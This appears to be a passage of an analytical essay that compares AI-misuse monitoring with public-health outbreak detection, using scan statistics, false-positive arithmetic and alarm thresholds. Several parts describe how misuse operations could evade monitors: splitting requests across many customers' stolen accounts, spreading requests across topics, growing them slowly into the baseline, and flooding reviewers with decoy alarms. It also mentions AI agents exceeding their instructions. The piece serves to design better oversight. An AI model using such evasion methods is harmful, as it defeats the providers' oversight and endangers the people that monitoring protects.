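Sending flags to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's credentials or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, but badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse, as with the platform for virus researchers. OpenAI would still receive the category and severity of an alert and could use them to decide whether to act. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether its staff receive a comparable signal.

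### Patterns that no single customer can see

Separate storage makes it harder to detect an operation that uses accounts at many companies. Suppose an operation sends 400 requests on one subject through stolen credentials from 25 companies, 16 per company. Each company normally sends 100 requests on that subject, with a standard deviation of 10, so the operation raises each company's count by only 1.6 standard deviations. If each company's monitor raises an alarm at 150 requests, the chance that any of the 25 will do so is only about 1%.

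Together, the companies normally send 2,500 requests on the subject, with a standard deviation of 50. The same 400 requests now raise the total by eight standard deviations, and a monitor with a threshold of 2,750 would detect them more than 99% of the time. Merging neighbouring cells gives the same gain.

The provider wouldn't need anyone's conversations for this calculation. Each company's monitor could report how many requests fell into each cell, as long as all the monitors used the same cells. To protect confidential information, each monitor could add random noise to its count. If that noise had a standard deviation of 10, the combined excess would still be about 5.7 standard deviations. But the monitors would have to report these counts routinely, because a system that shares information only after an individual customer triggers an alert would usually share nothing about this operation.

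Metadata can also reveal links between customers. OpenAI's definition of zero data retention covers prompts and responses, so a provider might still be able to compare network addresses or request volumes, much as Anthropic does when it looks for distillation networks. Such comparisons would help if the attackers used the same proxy for all 25 companies, but they wouldn't reveal that unrelated people had started using a model for the same new purpose.

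Neither company's announcement gives its system's detection rate or false positive rate. A customer who receives no alerts therefore can't tell whether there was no misuse or the monitor missed it. Both companies could measure the detection rate by injecting artificial operations, each divided among 1, 5 or 25 test customers. Comparing the results would show how much sensitivity the system loses when an operation is spread across more customers.

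## Rationing alarms: disease clusters in New York and rare conversations in ChatGPT

Someone has to check each alarm, so a monitor's threshold should depend partly on how many people are available. Public health departments have worked under this constraint for years. According to *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017), they collect more data than they can examine report by report, so they need statistical methods to pick out possible outbreaks.

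New York City's health department receives about 1,000 reports of communicable disease a day from doctors and laboratories. Since 2014, a program has searched them every morning for patients who fell ill near each other at about the same time. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) describes the first year and a half of this search. The search covers 35 diseases, including malaria, the gut infection shigellosis, and legionellosis. People catch legionellosis by inhaling contaminated water droplets, and it can cause fatal pneumonia.

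### Trying every place and every period

The program uses a *scan statistic*, which searches a huge number of overlapping areas and periods for the one with the most surprising number of cases. New York uses the version that Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) developed in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*. Each combination of area and period is treated as a cylinder, whose base is a circle on the map around a neighbourhood and whose height is a number of days up to the most recent one. In the daily search, the circle can contain up to half of all cases, and the period is at most 30 days for most diseases.

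The program first works out how many cases each cylinder should contain. If a neighbourhood z had c_z cases over the past year, the whole city had c_d cases on day d, and the city's total for the year was C, the expected number for that neighbourhood and day is

μ_zd = c_z × c_d / C

The cylinder's expected count, μ, is the sum of these. For example, if five neighbourhoods together usually have 2.3% of the city's cases and the city has 100 cases during the period, the expected count is 2.3. This method requires no population figures, and it adjusts for neighbourhoods that always report more cases and for seasons when the whole city does.

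If the cylinder contains more cases than expected, the program compares the observed count c with μ using the ratio

(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

and keeps the cylinder with the highest ratio. The highest of many thousands of ratios will look impressive even when nothing has happened. To find out how high it gets by chance, the program shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times, leaves the places as they are, and repeats the whole search each time. If the real result ranks R-th among the 1,000, its p-value is R/1,000. This corrects for testing many cylinders on one day, as a Bonferroni correction does for many cells.

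*Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* (New, McLean and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to two years of acute hepatitis C cases. The top cylinder contained five of the state's 231 cases, where 0.29 were expected. The natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio was 9.65, and its p-value was 0.02.

Shuffling also accounts for chance variation in the baseline. When Kulldorff and colleagues instead treated each area's count from a week earlier as its exact expected count, they found at least one "significant" cluster on each of 365 days.

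### A threshold of 100 days

A p-value below 0.05 is a common standard for a single test, but the New York program runs every day. Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* that this standard would produce about 18 false signals a year for each disease. The department therefore uses the *recurrence interval*, the time in which chance alone would be expected to produce one cluster at least as unusual as the one detected. For a daily search, this is 1/p days. Staff receive an email when the interval reaches 100 days, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01.

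The table shows how many signals a year each threshold would have produced. The last column gives the most signals that chance should produce for one disease.

| Recurrence interval | All 35 diseases | Legionellosis | The other 34 | Chance, one disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 days | 70 | 11 | 58 | 12 |
| Over 100 days | 28 | 9 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Over 365 days | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Staff considered 28 a reasonable number to investigate. Greene and colleagues don't report how many were real outbreaks, but the table shows that legionellosis produced nine signals a year at the strictest threshold. Chance would produce at most one, so most of the nine probably had another cause. The other 34 diseases together also produced about nine, all of which could be due to chance.

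The recurrence interval is easy to misread, and *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health‐related surveillance* (Woodall, Marshall and colleagues, 2008) set out to clarify its definition. The interval counts days with an alarm, and a chance cluster can cause alarms several days in a row because each day's search uses mostly the same data as the previous day's. As a result, there are fewer separate false alarms than the interval suggests. Researchers still disagree about how to correct for earlier searches. *Assessing spatial variability in observed infectious disease spread* notes that a formal correction reduces the power to detect real clusters.

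The interval also applies to only one disease. The department runs 38 searches a day, including separate searches for three diseases in young children. Across all these searches, a cluster with an interval of 500 days could therefore appear by chance as often as every 13 days.

### Three days' warning in the Bronx

On Friday, July 17, 2015, the program found a cluster with exactly that interval, eight legionellosis cases over eight days in the South Bronx. Staff investigating individual cases noticed the increase independently on Monday, and a hospital nurse called about it on Tuesday. *Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak Caused by Endemic Strain of Legionella pneumophila, New York* links 138 cases and 16 deaths to a single cooling tower.

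People would have discovered this outbreak without the program, so the program only gave them a three-day head start. It helped more in discovering a shigellosis outbreak in Brooklyn, because the department doesn't routinely investigate individual cases of that disease. The program detected that outbreak in mid-November 2014, two or three weeks after the outbreak began, when there were nine cases. Staff then visited schools and daycare centres to promote handwashing.

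A strong signal can still be unimportant. One giardiasis cluster had a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, the highest that 999 shuffles can produce, but the department took no action because all six patients lived in one household and had caught the infection abroad. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend counting only one case per household when such clusters cause too many alarms. Similarly, an AI provider can count users instead of requests.

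Interviews often settle the question quickly. In May 2019, the program flagged five people with salmonellosis. Within a day, interviewers learned that three of them had eaten prepared food from the same grocery store, according to *Salmonellosis Outbreak Detected by Automated Spatiotemporal Analysis* (Latash, Greene and colleagues, 2020). The investigation eventually found 15 patients who had eaten food from that store.

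### Good results with diagnoses, poor ones with symptoms

Later evaluations show how much these successes depend on the data and on the size of the outbreak. *Simulation of Legionnaires’ disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, USA* (Orkis, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) added three simulated outbreaks to real case reports and measured the delay from the third case to the first alarm, using a threshold of 100 days.

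| Simulated outbreak | Duration | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 38 days | 5 days |
| 84 cases | 82 days | 33 to 38 days, depending on the search window |
| 10 cases | 163 days | Never detected |

A threshold of 20 days shortened the delay for the first two outbreaks but produced more false alarms.

Small outbreaks were also the problem in *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* (Edens, Alden and colleagues, 2019), which simulated four years of daily searches in ten areas of the United States with a p-value threshold of 0.05. The searches produced 39 signals, none of which matched the 36 clusters that health departments had found by other means. Those clusters had a median of two cases, and 19 involved travel or lasted too long for the search to detect. The researchers couldn't investigate the 39 signals, so some may have been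 real, but chance alone could explain that number. They concluded that the method is best suited to dense cities with many cases.

*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) reports New York's own injection test, which used a different kind of data. The researchers added small simulated outbreaks to records of emergency-room visits, which a program had sorted into syndromes by searching for words such as "cough". In the tests by location, the outbreaks added an average of two patients a day to each affected postcode, where the normal count was about four with a standard deviation of five. With a false positive rate of 5%, the space-time permutation scan detected none of the 120 outbreaks, and the best alternative detected 3%. For every method, fewer than 7% of alarms were correct, although the researchers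 counted any real outbreaks in the data as false alarms.

AI traffic is more like the emergency-room records than the legionellosis reports. Each legionellosis report comes with a laboratory result, and New York had only 434 a year, so eight in one neighbourhood stood out. An AI provider has free text that a program has sorted into approximate groups, each containing a lot of ordinary traffic. The success of the daily disease search is therefore weak evidence that a similar search would work on AI traffic.

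### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

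Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites these figures alongside OpenAI's count of 800 million weekly users at the time. Using that count, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. Some people are in both groups.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improve.

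### Eleven false flags for each true one

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (OpenAI hasn't published its classifier's error rates, so these are only examples.) A million messages contain 100 real cases, and the classifier finds 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 messages, or 11 false flags for each true one. In general, with a detection rate s and a false positive rate f, the number of false flags per true one is

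f(1 − ε) / (sε)

so it grows as the prevalence ε falls. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The same arithmetic makes prevalence hard to estimate. In this example, the classifier flags 0.109% of messages, eleven times the true prevalence. A provider that knows both error rates can correct for this:

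ε = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

But if it assumes a false positive rate of 0.09% when the real rate is 0.1%, its estimate is 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true figure. If it assumes 0.11%, the estimate falls below zero.

It is better to have experts read a sample of the flagged messages. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 83 real cases, give or take 17, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The cases the classifier missed are much harder to count because there are only ten among nearly a million unflagged messages. Experts would have to read about 100,000 of those messages to find one.

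### A second check, or a count for the whole group

A second classifier can remove many of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, a million messages leave 81 true flags and 50 false ones. At two minutes per flag, review takes about 4 hours instead of 36, but the system now misses 19 of the 100 cases instead of 10. The second classifier also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both mistake fiction about madness for real cases, and the second keeps half of the false flags, about six false flags remain for each true one.

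At a billion messages a day, even the better version would overwhelm reviewers with 131,000 flags, enough work for about 550 people. Automatic responses aren't limited by the number of reviewers. For example, OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, which does little harm when the flag is wrong.

Group-level tests save work by narrowing down which flags reviewers need to read. Suppose a cell receives 10,000 messages a week, and the classifier normally flags 11 of them. If a new use adds 30 messages and the classifier catches 27 of them, its usual rate, the count rises to 38, an excess of about eight standard deviations. A reviewer who opens only this cell finds 28 true flags and 10 false ones. This works for misuse that falls into one cell, but people in a mental health crisis may write about almost anything, so their messages may be spread across many cells.

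Grouping by user suits them better, provided that the threshold accounts for checking many messages from each user. If everyone sends 100 messages a week, 9.5% of ordinary users will be falsely flagged at least once. Only 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, so raising an alarm after a single flag would produce about 136 false alarms for each true one. If the monitor instead required three flags in a week, only 0.015% of ordinary users would reach that number by chance. Assuming affected users send as many messages as others, OpenAI's percentages imply that about one in seven of their messages shows signs, so an average affected user would easily reach three flags. The monitor would raise about one false alarm for every five true ones. It would still flag some novelists every week and miss people who send only one or two worrying messages.

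### What a lower threshold costs

A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several days. One of the methods that Mathes and colleagues tested, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running total for each cell:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + score − 0.5)

The score is how many standard deviations the day's count is above normal. On ordinary days, the total tends to fall back towards zero. If a new use raises the average score to 1, the total climbs by about half a point a day until it crosses the threshold.

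The table applies this to 10,000 cells that each normally receive 100 requests a day. A new use adds 10 requests a day to one cell, and a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm. The figures come from a standard approximation, which assumes that the normal level is known and that daily counts are independent.

| Threshold | Expected delay | False alarms a month | Reviewer hours a month | New requests before the alarm |
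|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 days | 890 | 440 | 83 |
| 6 | 12 days | 117 | 58 | 123 |
| 8 | 16 days | 16 | 8 | 163 |
| 10 | 20 days | 2 | 1 | 203 |
| 12 | 24 days | 0.3 | 0.1 | 243 |

Each step down the table adds four days of delay and cuts false alarms by more than 85%. If the harm builds up slowly, the delay from a fairly strict threshold does little damage. Real traffic would produce worse figures. In the New York test, this method detected fewer than 2% of the citywide outbreaks, the lowest share of the six methods that monitored only changes over time.

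A provider can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of extra false alarms with the harm that earlier detection prevents. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and one new dangerous use appears each year. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 adds about 163 false alarms a year, which cost about $8,000, and detects the new use four days sooner. This change is worthwhile if the use does more than about $2,000 of harm a day. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about $15,000 a day, and from 6 to 4 if it exceeds about $116,000 a day.

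The calculation for individual messages is similar. With 11 false flags for each true one, finding one real case takes about 12 reviews, or 24 minutes. That is little time to spend helping someone in danger. But if false flags led to calls to the police, the harm to the 11 people wrongly flagged could easily outweigh the benefit of finding the real case.

These calculations assume that the provider can hire enough reviewers. If it can't, extra false alarms also delay the response to real ones, and a lower threshold may make detection slower. The provider can rank alarms and check only as many as its staff can handle. Waiting can also make the ranking clearer. *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey* describes a cluster whose recurrence interval was 184 days at the first signal and reached 8,130 years at its peak.

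For the most serious harms, a single case justifies a response. Levin-Rector and colleagues don't recommend their system for anthrax or botulism, because one case of either is an emergency. A provider could similarly review every credible request for help with a biological weapon, no matter how many false alarms that caused, and rely on counts for less urgent risks.

### No fixed map, and opponents who adapt

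A scan statistic can work without geographic data. New York looked for unusual increases in particular types of salmonella by assigning each type arbitrary coordinates instead of using a map. The city later began scanning a family tree of bacteria and viruses, in which each branch divides into smaller, more closely related groups. Greene, Latash and colleagues (2025) report in *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* that a year of weekly scans for salmonellosis produced 15 credible clusters and revealed two errors in the data. A provider could scan a hierarchy of conversation clusters, such as Clio's, in the same way to find growth in broad or narrow topics.

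But the hierarchy has to stay the same long enough to provide a baseline. A census tract stays in the same place from one year to the next, but a new embedding model can move every conversation, and a new clustering run can redraw every cell. The provider would then have to reprocess old conversations, which it can do only if it has kept them. Even the genetic tree needed constant maintenance, and the New York researchers found it challenging to keep its labels timely and specific. A new use of AI may have no branch of its own until someone clusters the traffic again.

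The scan also measures each area's share of the total, so a drop in other areas can look like a local increase. When schools close and homework questions disappear, many other topics will make up a larger share of AI traffic even if nobody asks about them more often.

Alarms about AI misuse are also harder to confirm than alarms about salmonellosis. Patients usually have no reason to hide what they ate, and a laboratory can compare their bacteria, but people who misuse AI have good reason to lie about their purpose. A provider may never learn whether an alarm was correct, and without that knowledge it can't measure its false alarm rate or adjust its threshold with much confidence.

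Unlike bacteria, people can also change their behaviour to stay below an alarm threshold. They can spread requests over more topics and accounts, or increase them so slowly that the growth becomes part of the baseline. New York's staff can remove past outbreaks from the baseline, but only those they know about. Attackers could also overload the reviewers on purpose. In the example with a threshold of 8, false alarms take about eight hours of review a month. Sending enough harmless requests to set off alarms in 100 other cells would add another 50 hours.
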